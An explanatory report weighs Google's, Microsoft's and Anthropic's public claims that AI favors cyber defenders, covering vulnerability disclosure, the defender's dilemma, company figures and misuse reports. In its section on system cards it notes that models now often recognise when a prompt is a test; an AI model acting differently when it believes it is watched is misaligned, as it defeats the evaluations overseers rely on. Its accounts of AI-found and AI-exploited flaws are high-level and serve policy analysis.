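# Frontier AI companies' public positions on whether AI favors cyber defenders

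## What it means to say AI favors cyber defenders

Frontier AI companies, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies, along with Microsoft and others, have said publicly that AI can help the people who protect computer systems (defenders) more than the people who break into them (attackers). They disagree about when this will happen, under what conditions, and for which defenders. Scholars discuss the question using a term from military studies, "offense-defense balance". *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term to mean how much each side has to invest, compared with the other, to win.

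People use the phrase "AI favors defenders" to make several different claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how people find and fix security flaws.

### One flaw, from discovery to installation

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that someone could use to break security. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has coordinated the reporting of such flaws since 1988. Its definition in *Vulnerability* covers programming mistakes, poor configuration choices and unexpected interactions between systems.

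Suppose thousands of hospitals and offices run a file-transfer program with a flaw that lets outsiders read files without a password. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides what happens next into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

In the discovery phase, a researcher finds the mistake. An attacker may have found it earlier, and the researcher usually has no way of knowing. Until the software's maker learns of the flaw, it is called a zero-day, and no fix exists. To attack someone through the flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or a procedure that turns a vulnerability into a working attack. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compares an exploit to a crowbar in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) and adds that a sophisticated exploit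 can take people days or weeks to build.

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the maintainer and publishes the details only once there is a fix or a set time has passed. CERT/CC describes the purpose as reducing the adversary's advantage during the repair, since if a warning were published before a fix, attackers would learn where to look and users could do nothing about it. The maintainer checks the report's accuracy, ranks it against other pending reports, and then writes and tests a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Any attacker who already knows of the flaw can keep using it during this time.

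When the maker releases the patch and describes the flaw, the zero-day becomes an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that many users have not yet patched. Hospitals and offices learn that they must update, but attackers who had never heard of the flaw also learn that it exists and roughly where it is. Users then need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw.

A patch protects users only once they have installed it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) says that how quickly this happens depends heavily on the kind of product. A company that runs its software as an online service can often update most customers quickly. Ordinary software stays unpatched until its owner acts, and some embedded devices need a firmware upgrade or even physical replacement. Hospitals and utilities often cannot take a system offline to update it. Security workers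 call a vulnerability a "forever day" when it will stay unpatched because the maker has abandoned the product or gone out of business, or because the owner has decided never to install the fix.

An AI system that only finds flaws therefore speeds up one of the six phases. If the maintainers and the hospitals work no faster than before, the extra flaws it finds pile up unpatched, and an attacker with similar tools could find them too.

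The term "zero-day" can be confusing. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* gives three meanings for "zero-day vulnerability", which differ on whether the test is the maker's knowledge, the public's knowledge or the existence of a fix. Google's threat analysts count a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploited it before a public patch, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). By that definition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) tracked 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. An AI company that announces how many zero-days its model has found is counting discoveries, which may be good news for defenders, rather than vulnerabilities already used in attacks.

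### Dual use and the defender's dilemma

Cybersecurity skill is dual use, meaning that the same ability serves protection and attack. The researcher and the attacker in the example read the same code and look for the same kind of input, one that makes the program do something its maker did not intend. They differ only in what they do after finding it. In China, according to IAPS, newly found vulnerabilities go to the state, which then chooses whether to report them to developers or keep them for offensive operations.

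Writing exploits is also dual use. In penetration testing, security workers attack a network with its owner's permission to learn which weaknesses matter most. These tests are expensive and require scarce experts, so a model that can carry out attacks could make testing available to organizations that now go without it. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) warns that attackers can use newly found flaws faster and at greater scale, and tells defenders to look for places where AI can assist them.

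Writing patches and watching a network for intruders are skills that mostly help defenders, while composing deceptive emails mostly helps attackers. A test result showing that a model can find or exploit flaws does not establish which side gains, because that depends on who has the model, how many flaws there are to find, and how much work each side still has to do after a flaw is found. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, considered how AI might change each, and concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer.

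Many people nonetheless assume that attackers have the easier job. They usually express this as the defender's dilemma, the saying that an attacker needs to succeed once while a defender must succeed every time. An early printed version appears in *Writing Secure Code* (Microsoft Press, December 2002), whose table of contents breaks the dilemma into four principles. The defender must defend all points, while the attacker can pick the weakest. The defender also can prepare only for known attacks, must stay constantly vigilant, and must play by the rules, while the attacker has none of these constraints. Google later made the dilemma the starting point of its case for AI.

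The saying leaves out much of how intrusions work. Attackers usually need to do more than get through one hole. An intruder who wants patient records, for example, must also find the right machine, gain access to it and copy the data out, while avoiding detection at every step. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich (2009) reversed the saying in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, pointing out that a defender needs to spot only one sign of the intruder to start a response. Bigger intrusions leave more signs. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compared the two considerations and judged it unclear how AI will change the balance between them.

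The intruder's dilemma also has limits. Bejtlich conceded that detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which the team often doesn't control. The dilemma also matters little to an attacker who isn't trying to hide. In January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected essentially every vulnerable machine on the internet in under ten minutes, according to *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026) by Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who was working at an investment bank at the time. Everyone noticed the worm, but that made no difference. Speed could weaken the dilemma in targeted attacks as well, because a faster intruder gives the defender less time to notice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) observed that human working time often holds cyber operations back, and that sufficiently capable AI could remove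 this bottleneck.

### Four claims that sound alike

Defenders can do well on one scale and badly on another, so any claim about who is "ahead" needs to specify the scale. *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* (Healey, 2021) distinguishes five: a single system against a threat, one attacker against one defender, the ongoing contest between hostile operators on a network, campaigns between states, and all attackers against all defenders across the internet. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) reports figures from the research firm Cyentia showing that the largest companies are a third less likely to suffer an incident than in 2008, while small businesses are twice as likely. If a company uses "defenders" to mean its own large customers, its claim could be true of them but not of other defenders.

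Even with the scale fixed, company statements often run together four claims. The sentences in quotation marks are invented.

- Defenders are ahead now. "Security teams that use today's models close holes faster than criminals can exploit them."
- Defenders will be ahead in the long run. "Once AI has cleaned up the world's software, attackers will find little left to use."
- Defenders will be ahead if governments and companies follow certain policies. "Defenders will win if trusted security teams get the strongest models first and governments pay for patching."
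- AI helps defenders more than before but leaves attackers ahead. "AI has narrowed the gap, although breaking in is still easier than keeping people out."

The claim about the present is the easiest to test, though harder than it looks. Healey and Jain listed the signs they would expect if defenders were gaining, and sorted them into threat, vulnerability and consequence. Attackers would have to switch to harder methods and would lose access to systems sooner. Serious flaws would become rarer and would not remain unfixed for years. Incidents and losses would fall. In July 2025 the signs for threat and vulnerability looked fairly good. The security firm Mandiant reported that the time organizations took to detect and eject intruders had dropped from over 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. But the consequences looked bad. Cyentia put the median loss from an incident at 15 times its 2008 level.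 Either side of the argument could find a supporting figure here. Losses ought to weigh most in judging whether defenders are ahead, because quicker detection is useful only if it reduces harm. None of these trends isolates the effect of AI, and most began long before the current models.

A single figure can also support opposite conclusions. Healey and Jain gave the example of zero-days, which had risen by more than half between 2022 and 2023, by Google's count at the time. Attackers might have been finding more flaws, or defenders might have been patching known flaws so quickly that attackers had to use new ones.

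The prediction that AI will favor defenders in the long run is very hard to disprove if it has no date attached. A rise in attacks does not refute it, because the advantage could still arrive after several terrible years. The relevant evidence is whether serious software flaws become scarcer. The prediction would gain support if each new model searched the same well-examined program and found fewer serious flaws than the last, and if new programs shipped with fewer. It would lose support if successive models kept finding serious flaws at the same rate, or if programmers added flaws as fast as others removed them. Both outcomes are plausible. Healey described a possible "cleansing forest fire" that burns through old, weak software and leaves sounder code behind, but called the protected future beyond it speculative. Lohn expected AI to help defenders design less vulnerable systems, and also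 to produce more products, and more complex ones, for them to defend.

A conditional claim can be tested only if its condition has been met. If governments never pay for patching and attacks get worse, the invented sentence above has not been disproved, because nobody has tried the recommended policy. It would be wrong if governments paid, the trusted teams got the models first, and defenders still lost ground. The best evidence would compare similar organizations with and without the policy, such as hospitals that did and did not receive help with patching. The condition itself also needs checking. "Defenders will win if everyone installs every patch at once" is close to true but useless, because nobody can meet the condition. Some conditions are demanding in less obvious ways, and some would bring more customers to the company that proposes them.

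The claim that AI has narrowed the gap between attackers and defenders is different from the claim that defenders are ahead, because AI can help defenders more and still leave attackers with the advantage. Suppose that breaking into a firm costs an attacker $1,000 and preventing the break-in costs the firm $10,000. If AI halves the attacker's cost and cuts the firm's cost to a quarter, the firm spends $2,500 against the attacker's $500. The ratio has fallen from ten to one to five to one, but defense still costs more than attack. The firm may also face more attempts, because each one costs half as much as before. Showing that AI has narrowed the gap would require measuring what it saves each side, for example in hours per flaw fixed and hours per successful intrusion. Larger savings for attackers would count against the claim. Figures for defenders' savings alone, which are what a seller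 of defensive tools is most likely to have, can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

### What the companies publish

Much of the evidence for testing AI companies' claims comes from the companies themselves. IAPS noted that most evaluations of AI cyber capabilities rely primarily on reporting by the developer. These include the evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, although the UK government's AI Security Institute also ran its own tests of the model. The reliability of a company's account depends partly on the kind of document it appears in.

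A policy paper sets out what a company thinks governments and other firms should do. It is good evidence of the company's official position and the conditions attached to it, but its factual claims need independent support. The same is true of an open letter signed by several companies or experts. A warning signed by rivals is informative, but all of them had to accept the wording, so it tends to leave out numbers, deadlines and points of dispute.

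Research posts describe specific work, such as a search for flaws in a well-known program. Outsiders can check the central facts when the maintainers confirm the flaws and publish the fixes, but they usually cannot check how many searches found nothing, how many false alarms the staff discarded, or how much expert help the model had. These posts can establish that a model found certain flaws, but they seldom report how many users have since installed the patches.

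When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. System cards are the best public source for what a model did under stated test conditions, and they sometimes include results unfavorable to the company. But test conditions differ from real networks, which may have alert staff and unfamiliar equipment. Models also now regularly recognize that a prompt is part of a test, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and this makes it harder to infer from a test how a model will behave in use. Most of the cyber tests in a system card measure the ability to find and exploit flaws, which is dual-use, so a high score is a gain for anyone who has the model, whether attacker or defender.

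Misuse reports are a company's accounts of attackers it caught using its models. They show that certain kinds of attack have happened, which no laboratory test can do, but they are a poor guide to how common those attacks are. They omit attackers the company did not detect, those who used other companies' models, and those who ran open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on their own machines. If a company's reported cases double in a year, attackers may have doubled their use of AI, or the company may have hired more investigators.

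## Google's and Microsoft's case that AI offsets attackers' structural advantages

Google released *Secure, Empower, Advance*, a policy paper on the defender's dilemma, at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. In it, Google explains why attackers have the easier job and argues that AI is the best opportunity to reverse this and give defenders a "decisive advantage". The claim is about the long run, and Google attached conditions to it and gave no date. Microsoft made a similar claim for one of its own products in 2023 and has since become more guarded.

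### Why attackers have the easier job

Google traced the dilemma to three causes, the oldest of which is the internet's design. The internet's original designers wanted messages to arrive even if part of the network failed, and they paid little attention to verifying who had sent a message or what the sender was allowed to do. Later engineers have added security features to some of the basic protocols, but such changes take a generation and can break older equipment.

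Growing complexity is another cause. Developers cope with complicated software by building simpler layers on top of it, which hide the complexity without removing it. Flaws arise where the layers meet, such as when a programmer misunderstands another component's behavior, an administrator misconfigures a network, or a company forgets that an old device is still online.

Google also described imbalances of resources, attention and information. Millions of organizations hold something that attackers want, and most have no IT staff, let alone security specialists. Specialists at large companies must sort through large numbers of alerts and prepare for dozens of kinds of attack, while an attacker can concentrate on one target or wait for a mistake. Attackers can also keep a zero-day secret and use it for years. Over 40% of the zero-days that Google discovered in 2022 were variants of previously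 reported flaws, which suggests that software makers often fixed one instance of a mistake but not similar ones.

Google gave little detail on how AI would repair the old protocols. It argued mainly that AI could address the other causes by giving skills to defenders who have none, managing complexity, and taking away attackers' secret knowledge of flaws.

### Who gains more skill

Google argued that AI may make attackers better but will help defenders much more, because anyone who attacks computer systems already has some skill, while many organizations have no ability to defend themselves. It cited early studies in which inexperienced workers gained more from AI than skilled ones. If the same holds in security, a construction firm that goes from no protection to a competent AI assistant gains more than a criminal who was already competent.

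The comparison is uneven because it counts all organizations but only the people who already attack. It leaves out people who have a motive but lack the skill, and a tool could turn them into attackers. If AI helps beginners most, it should help beginners at crime too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people can break into small firms and another 50,000 would try if they knew how. An AI tool might add little to the skill of the 1,000, but if it enables a tenth of the others, the firms face 6,000 attackers.

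*Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, makes this objection. Unskilled hackers have long relied on tools that other people wrote, and the number of potential attackers grew as those tools spread. AI is now increasing that number dramatically. People who gain the ability without the training are also often outside any professional community that would hold them to its rules.

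Google expected more attackers to use AI over time. It compared AI with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, ready-made toolkits that give people with limited resources the means to attack. It still judged that AI would help defense far more overall, but that judgment depends heavily on the number of new attackers, which Google did not estimate.

Unskilled organizations also tend to adopt new tools last. A firm without IT staff has nobody to choose an AI security product, install it and check its work. Multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, is a much simpler tool. By Microsoft's count it prevents over 99% of unauthorized access attempts, yet adoption remains uneven, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*.

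Google replies that technology companies should build AI into the devices, browsers and cloud services that people already use, so that customers don't have to buy it separately. Its precedent is cloud computing, where a provider's specialists already patch infrastructure for customers. The reply is convincing for spam filters and browser warnings, which work without any effort from the user, but weaker for a hospital's aging equipment. Royal Hansen, Google's vice president for security engineering, told Congress that the vast majority of successful attacks exploit legacy systems. Hansen (2025), in *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, presented AI as a way to modernize these systems, but somebody has to do that work and pay for it.

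Google's later experience searching its own products for flaws suggests that AI does not fully replace an expert. In *The 4 lessons that guided AI Threat Defense*, Betz (2026), the chief information security officer of Google Cloud, reported that the best results came from combining a product specialist, an AI model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools and organizes its work. For a team that can have only two of these, Betz recommended the specialist and the harness. A weaker model with good experts does better than the best model without them. Searching a huge body of code is harder than protecting a small office, so the lesson may not fully apply there, but it counts against the idea that organizations without experts will gain the most.

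### Whether AI reduces complexity

Google expects AI to read code and settings that no person has time to read. An AI system can explain what an unfamiliar file does, warn a programmer about an unsafe choice before the software ships, or flag permissions an employee never uses. Google also hoped that AI would help rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent the type of mistake behind the most severe flaws. Removing a whole class of flaws helps defenders more than patching them one at a time, because they don't have to rush to install each patch.

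But AI also helps people write more software. Google acknowledged this in 2024 and expected AI to worsen the complexity problem unless someone intervened. Companies are also giving AI systems access to their files, email and customer records, and each of these systems needs its own protection. Some 88% of enterprises are experimenting with AI agents, according to a staff summary of its annual threat report that Microsoft (2026) published in November. Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, told Congress that attackers were targeting the libraries and connectors that link AI models to other software (Joyce, 2026).

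Google answers that developers should build AI systems securely from the start, and that companies can use AI to reduce the amount of code they depend on. Betz said that for open-source software, Google's engineers find and fix flaws in foundational code, replace peripheral outside components with custom code, and use AI to move critical older code into memory-safe languages. Few organizations could copy this. For everyone else, the premise needs evidence that AI removes serious flaws faster than programmers using AI add them, and Google's 2024 paper contained none.

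### Whether attackers lose their secrets

Google argued that AI would let defenders find so many flaws that attackers would have few zero-days left. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and an attacker secretly knows five. If the maker uses AI to find and fix 80, and the attacker's five are no harder to find than the rest, the attacker can expect to keep one. If the maker does this before release, those 80 flaws never reach users. Google thought this could "reduce or even flip" the information imbalance, and rejected the worry that AI would lead to more zero-day attacks.

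But an attacker who also has AI can find many of the same 80 flaws and exploit them until customers install the patches.

In Rosenblatt's *How AI can boost defenders* (2026), an interview that Google published on its own site in February, Schneier said that attackers benefit more from AI in the short term, because so much old code is vulnerable and because attackers have no bureaucracy or procurement rules to slow them down. He thought defenders would probably benefit more in the long term, because a flaw they fix is gone for good and developers could eventually build AI bug-finders into the tools they use to produce software. He added that he had not yet seen good defensive AI tools.

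Google's reply is to automate the fixing too. Hansen told Congress that finding vulnerabilities is "only half of the battle" and described CodeMender, a Google agent that writes patches. Joyce went further six months later, testifying that such agents effectively eliminate the human bottleneck. Eleven days after that, however, Betz described Google's own practice as constant autonomous patching that still includes human review. Joyce also proposed patching selectively. An unranked list of thousands of flaws will overwhelm a team, so Google's products are designed to identify which flaws an outsider could reach. This ranking requires an accurate map of the organization's network, which an organization with no IT staff is unlikely to have.

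### What Google's figures measure

Google supported the 2024 paper with results from its own products and teams.

| Result | What Google measured | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Share of bugs from its sanitizer tools that its Gemini model fixed | None |
| 51% | Time saved on incident analysts' written output | Work without generative AI |
| Up to 70% | Better detection of malicious scripts by VirusTotal, its file-scanning service | Traditional methods alone |
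| Up to 300% | Better identification of scripts that exploit vulnerabilities | Traditional tools |
| 38% | Better spam detection in Gmail | The earlier filter |
| Up to 30% | More code covered by automated tests that Gemini helped write, across over 120 projects | Existing tests |

Sanitizers are tools that flag errors, such as misuse of memory, while a program runs. Gemini patched 15% of the bugs they found, which came to hundreds of bugs. Google reasonably pointed out that even a low success rate saves a lot of work when there are so many bugs. Engineers still had to deal with the other 85%, and many sanitizer bugs are of no use to an attacker.

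The VirusTotal percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well the older tools did. A 70% improvement could mean catching 85 of 100 malicious scripts instead of 50, or 17 instead of 10. A 300% improvement means catching four times as many, so the older tools caught at most a quarter of the scripts in question. The percentages are also "up to" figures, which give the best results and don't show the typical improvement. Attackers can rewrite a script once they learn that a scanner catches it, so the gains may shrink over time.

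All of these results compare defenders who have AI with defenders who don't, so they don't show whether defenders gained more than attackers did. There was also little use of AI by attackers to measure in 2024, when Google had seen limited use of it in intrusions, mostly to deceive people.

### The conditions

In its paper, Google called defenders' success "by no means assured" and warned that, without careful intervention, AI could start an arms race that would prolong the dilemma far into the future. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was less careful at the launch, where he said that "AI gives defenders an edge", which is a claim about the present (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Warns Unfair AI Rules Could Empower Hackers, Harming Defense*). The launch post by two of Google's security leaders, *How AI can strengthen digital security* (Venables and Hansen, 2024), stayed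 closer to the paper. It described AI as a chance to tilt the balance and cautioned that insecure AI security tools could deepen the dilemma.

One condition is that defenders have better AI than attackers. Google thought defenders had a "tenuous" advantage in data, because a single security company can learn from attacks on hundreds or thousands of customers. It wanted companies and governments to pool such data. It also wanted limits on attackers' access to computing power, safeguards on widely available AI, and sanctions to keep the most advanced technology from hostile states. This condition now looks harder to meet, or at least less useful if met. Joyce testified in 2026 that attackers don't need breakthrough models, because they can get results from less sophisticated ones by building a good harness. Keeping the best models away from criminals would still limit what they can do, but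 it wouldn't stop them from searching for flaws automatically.

Google's other main condition concerns regulation. As the European Union was completing its AI Act, Google opposed several kinds of rules that it thought would restrict defenders but not attackers, who would ignore them. These included limits on AI in critical infrastructure, a right for users to opt out of AI security functions, and bans on training models with public data. The objection to opting out is a good one, since one user who turns off protection can give an intruder a way to reach everyone else on the network.

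Limits on AI in critical infrastructure, however, are also meant to prevent accidents. A defensive system with the authority to cut connections could shut down a hospital by mistake, and an attacker who took control of the system would gain the same authority. Google accepted that people must be able to audit, redirect and stop such systems, and asked that human oversight depend on the risk. It also asked governments not to restrict "market access" for AI security products and to ease their purchasing rules. Google sells these products, so it would gain customers from these changes whether or not defenders gained an advantage over attackers. The case for lighter rules could still be right, but it needs support from sources that don't sell the products.

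### Venables's forecast

The paper's forecast had no date. In March 2024 one of the paper's backers, Phil Venables, then chief information security officer of Google Cloud, told Cybersecurity Dive that generative AI would give defenders a significant advantage within three to five years. That period ends between March 2027 and March 2029, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

Venables's main reason was that a company can adapt an AI system to its own records, software and procedures, while an attacker's system has to be generic. He added that an attacker who had all the company's data would have no need to attack. He expected defenders' capability and productivity to increase at least tenfold.

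The argument is strongest when an outsider is probing one company. It is weaker when an attacker has found a flaw in a program that thousands of companies use, because the attacker needs to understand the program but needs to know very little about each victim. Once inside a network, an intruder can also use AI to read the company's documents and learn the network's layout, which reduces the defender's advantage when the defender needs it most. The advantage also depends on the company having this context in the first place, and many companies don't have an accurate list of their own machines.

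Venables said the signs to watch for were security teams getting more done, monitoring more systems with the same staff, and dealing with new threats sooner. He thought fewer attacks and incidents would then almost certainly follow. There is some reason to doubt that last step, because quicker detection went along with larger losses in the figures Healey and Jain collected.

He also said attackers had made so little use of AI by 2024 because their old methods still worked. If so, their limited use of it was not evidence that AI favored defenders, and they would turn to AI as soon as better defenses made the old methods fail.

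Kelly Shortridge of the cloud company Fastly doubted that generative AI mattered much to either side. In remarks from 2023 that Cybersecurity Dive reprinted, she called it "pretty much a solution in search of a problem", especially in security. She argued that defenders could already take advantages away from attackers by using modern software engineering and designing systems to recover from failure. AI has since proved much more useful than she suggested, for attackers as well as defenders. Her point about engineering has held up better, and Betz's program of removing and rewriting code is partly an example of it.

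### A warning from a Google executive

In October 2025 Heather Adkins, a senior security executive at Google, published a much more pessimistic assessment in the trade magazine CSO with Schneier and the security entrepreneur Gadi Evron. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that the balance had long favored attackers and that AI agents threatened "to tip the scales completely". The essay isn't a statement of Google's policy, but it contradicts a central premise of Google's 2024 paper, that AI would do relatively little for attackers because they already had skills. Adkins and her co-authors argued that AI could turn rare expertise into a commodity and give average criminals an outsized advantage.

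They argued that an AI agent can be useful to an attacker without being better than the best human hackers, because it needs to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They expected agents to excel eventually in all four. They also thought defenders could no longer assume, as they always had, that there would be some time to patch a flaw after it became known, or that keeping the details quiet would hold attackers back.

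Adkins and colleagues also sketched how defenders might recover, in four overlapping phases. AI would first make vulnerability research easier and open it to more people. Companies would then run such research routinely, much as they now run software delivery. Later they would build it into development, so that AI finds and repairs flaws before the software goes into use. In the last phase, organizations would patch software they had bought without waiting for its maker. Google had described a similar idea in 2024, called self-healing networks, and admitted that complete ones did not exist. Adkins and colleagues noted that a customer's patch might be wrong or clash with other software, and that it isn't clear who would then be liable.

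The essay describes all of this as speculation, including the fears about attackers. Its evidence is a set of incidents and competition results from the summer of 2025, which showed that AI could carry out many parts of an attack but did not show how often attackers succeeded with it. The essay is best read as a warning about what happens if defenders change nothing. It is compatible with Google's hope for the long run but hard to reconcile with any claim that defenders were already ahead.

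### Google's position in 2025 and 2026

Google's public statements since then are not entirely consistent. In early 2025 Walker thought defenders had the advantage at the time, according to TelecomTalk's *US Must Act Now to Protect AI Leadership and National Security*. In December Hansen told Congress that AI "can reverse" the defender's dilemma, which he still described as the main challenge in the field. Francis deSouza, who is Google Cloud's chief operating officer and runs its security products, wrote in *Forecasting 2026* that threats were intensifying but defenders had been gaining ground. In February 2026, in *How Google approaches critical security topics, from fundamentals to AI*, Hansen (2026) wrote that the game was changing for both sides and called the moment exciting and daunting.

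The most cautious statement came from Joyce, who told Congress in June 2026 that attackers "may have the initiative in the short term" to find and exploit flaws at scale. She described a difficult transition in which defenders harden existing software while attackers use AI to search it for new flaws. Google had recently caught criminals who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, and she expected that other such exploits were already in use. She ended by saying she hoped AI would give defenders a permanent advantage. In a white paper the same year, Google warned of a "critical risk window" that companies could not close by manual patching alone.

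Google's product executives were more confident. Betz wrote in the same month that AI had created a significant advantage for defenders, although he told them to assume that attackers' models would improve. In July, deSouza claimed in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage* (2026) that AI was delivering a "decisive defender's advantage". His reason, which Venables had also given in 2024, was that defenders know where their assets are, how their applications behave and which team owns what, while attackers have to probe from outside.

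DeSouza's main example was Morgan Stanley, a bank that uses Google's security products. He wrote that it had cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a cut of about 97%, and a 99.9% cut would bring the time below three seconds, so the two figures must describe different things or one of them is wrong. He also reported that attackers now move from the first stage of an attack to the second in 22 seconds, down from eight hours. If the 90-second and 22-second figures are both right, an attacker could be well into the second stage before even this bank responded. The example shows that a very large bank with a large security budget can respond much faster than before, but Morgan Stanley is very different from the accounting firm with no IT staff that Google worried about in 2024.

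Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because Joyce was describing all defenders and all the software they rely on, while deSouza was describing what customers could achieve with a product he was promoting. Both could be right if well-equipped companies are pulling ahead while the rest fall behind. Google hasn't said this explicitly, however, and deSouza's article alone gives a more optimistic picture than Congress received six weeks earlier.

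In a 2026 CTech interview, *The only way to win cyberwarfare is to let defenders fix vulnerabilities*, Hansen said that defenders can win only by fixing vulnerabilities as fast as attackers exploit them. This is the clearest statement of the condition on which Google's hopes depend, and it can be checked against patching records. Google's policy page, *How AI Can Reverse the Defender's Dilemma*, keeps the title of the 2024 argument and its phrase "once-in-a-generation moment".

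### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft made its boldest claim in March 2023, when it announced Security Copilot, an assistant for security analysts built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Vasu Jakkal, a corporate vice president in Microsoft's security business, said at the launch that the company was shifting the balance of power in defenders' favor. Attackers' use of AI did little to test that claim at first. A year later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that researchers had still seen no evidence that generative AI was substantially improving attackers' operations.

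By 2025 Microsoft's tone had changed. In that year's Digital Defense Report, an annual review of threats and defenses, Microsoft executives Amy Hogan-Burney and Igor Tsyganskiy listed what attackers were doing with AI. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, the list included deceiving people on a larger scale, moving through networks automatically, looking for vulnerabilities and evading security controls. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributed at least 52% of attacks with known motives to extortion or ransomware, and only 4% to espionage alone. People who attack for profit respond to costs, so anything that makes attacks cheaper is likely to bring more of them.

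Microsoft reported that its AI defenses had helped cut response times from hours to seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but it also warned of the need to stay alert. Like Google's 2024 figures, these times measure how fast one large defender works, and there is no comparable figure for attackers.

The next edition, Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026), came out on October 1, 2026, and does not conclude whether AI favors attackers or defenders. It describes AI as changing the time, information and access on which security depends, for both researchers and attackers. In the accompanying list of takeaways, Microsoft (2026) says that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, and that the same capabilities "can strengthen defense" by speeding up discovery, analysis and response. Microsoft also lists resilience, the ability to keep operating during and after an attack, as a core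 goal. It would have less reason to stress resilience if it expected defenders to gain a decisive advantage soon.

According to Microsoft's staff summary, the report predicts that the number of known but unpatched vulnerabilities will rise sharply for several years before it eventually declines. Part of the reason is that "a patch is also a disclosure", and AI makes it quicker to work out which flaw a patch repairs. This complicates Google's argument about secret flaws, because when a defender finds a flaw and the maker fixes it, the fix may deprive one attacker of a secret but also lets many others exploit the flaw for a time.

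Microsoft, like Joyce in remarks to Congress, expected a hard period followed by improvement. But Joyce looked forward to defenders gaining a permanent advantage, while Microsoft predicted only that the backlog would shrink, which could still leave attackers ahead. According to the summary, AI-run attacks remain few, and people still direct most complex intrusions.

Microsoft agrees with Google that size is an advantage. At the RSA security conference in March, Microsoft (2026) argued that every attack it disrupts yields information that improves detection, so its defenses get stronger over time. Google made nearly the same argument in 2024 about security companies that learn from thousands of customers. The argument is sensible, but the advantage it describes favors the largest vendors and their customers. Other organizations benefit only from what those vendors choose to share.

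Amazon, the other large cloud provider, has said less. In March 2024 Chris Betz, then the security chief of Amazon Web Services, told Cybersecurity Dive that it was too early to say whether generative AI would favor defenders or attackers. Venables gave his three-to-five-year forecast the same month, when neither company had evidence comparing the two sides. (Google Cloud introduced a security chief also named Chris Betz in June 2026.)

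## Anthropic's case for a dangerous transition followed by a defender advantage

Anthropic says AI will help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but only after a transitional period in which AI finds flaws faster than they can be fixed. Microsoft and Sandra Joyce of Google expected a similar order of events. Anthropic reached this view in steps between October 2025 and April 2026, and for about a month during that time it said defenders already had the advantage.

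### The inflection point

In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 3, 2025), Anthropic wrote that AI models had become useful for cybersecurity "in practice, not just theory", and called this an inflection point. In its tests, Claude's success rate on problems from hacking contests had doubled in six months. That summer, teams in a competition held by DARPA, the US defense research agency, had used Claude and other language models to search millions of lines of code, and had found real flaws as well as the ones the organizers had planted. Anthropic had also caught a criminal using Claude to run a data-extortion scheme that would once have taken a whole team, and a group resembling a Chinese state operation using Claude against telecommunications networks.

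This evidence shows both attackers and defenders getting more out of AI, but it doesn't compare their gains. Anthropic accordingly didn't say which side AI would favor. It said that progress or use might soon become very fast, and that defenders should start experimenting at once because adopting AI "will be key for defenders to keep pace". It also urged people not to "cede the cyber advantage derived from AI" to criminals, which implies that either side could still take the advantage. Anthropic's conclusion would have been wrong if AI had stayed marginal in security work, but within six months AI clearly had more than a marginal role.

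Anthropic said its researchers had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch flaws, and had avoided improving skills that clearly favor attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware. This approach assumed that a developer can strengthen a model's defensive skills without strengthening its offensive ones.

### From an advantage to a warning

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, during a search carried out with Mozilla, the browser's maker. Anthropic then gave the model the reported flaws and asked it to write exploits for them. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total, and both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections. Anthropic judged the model "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than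 at exploiting them" and added, "This gives defenders the advantage."

The evidence supports a narrower claim. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them is of little use to an unskilled criminal, but a skilled attacker can write the exploit without help, so the discovery alone is useful. The result also applied to only one model at one time. Anthropic recognized this. It thought the gap between finding and exploiting flaws was unlikely to last very long, and urged developers to make their software safer in the meantime.

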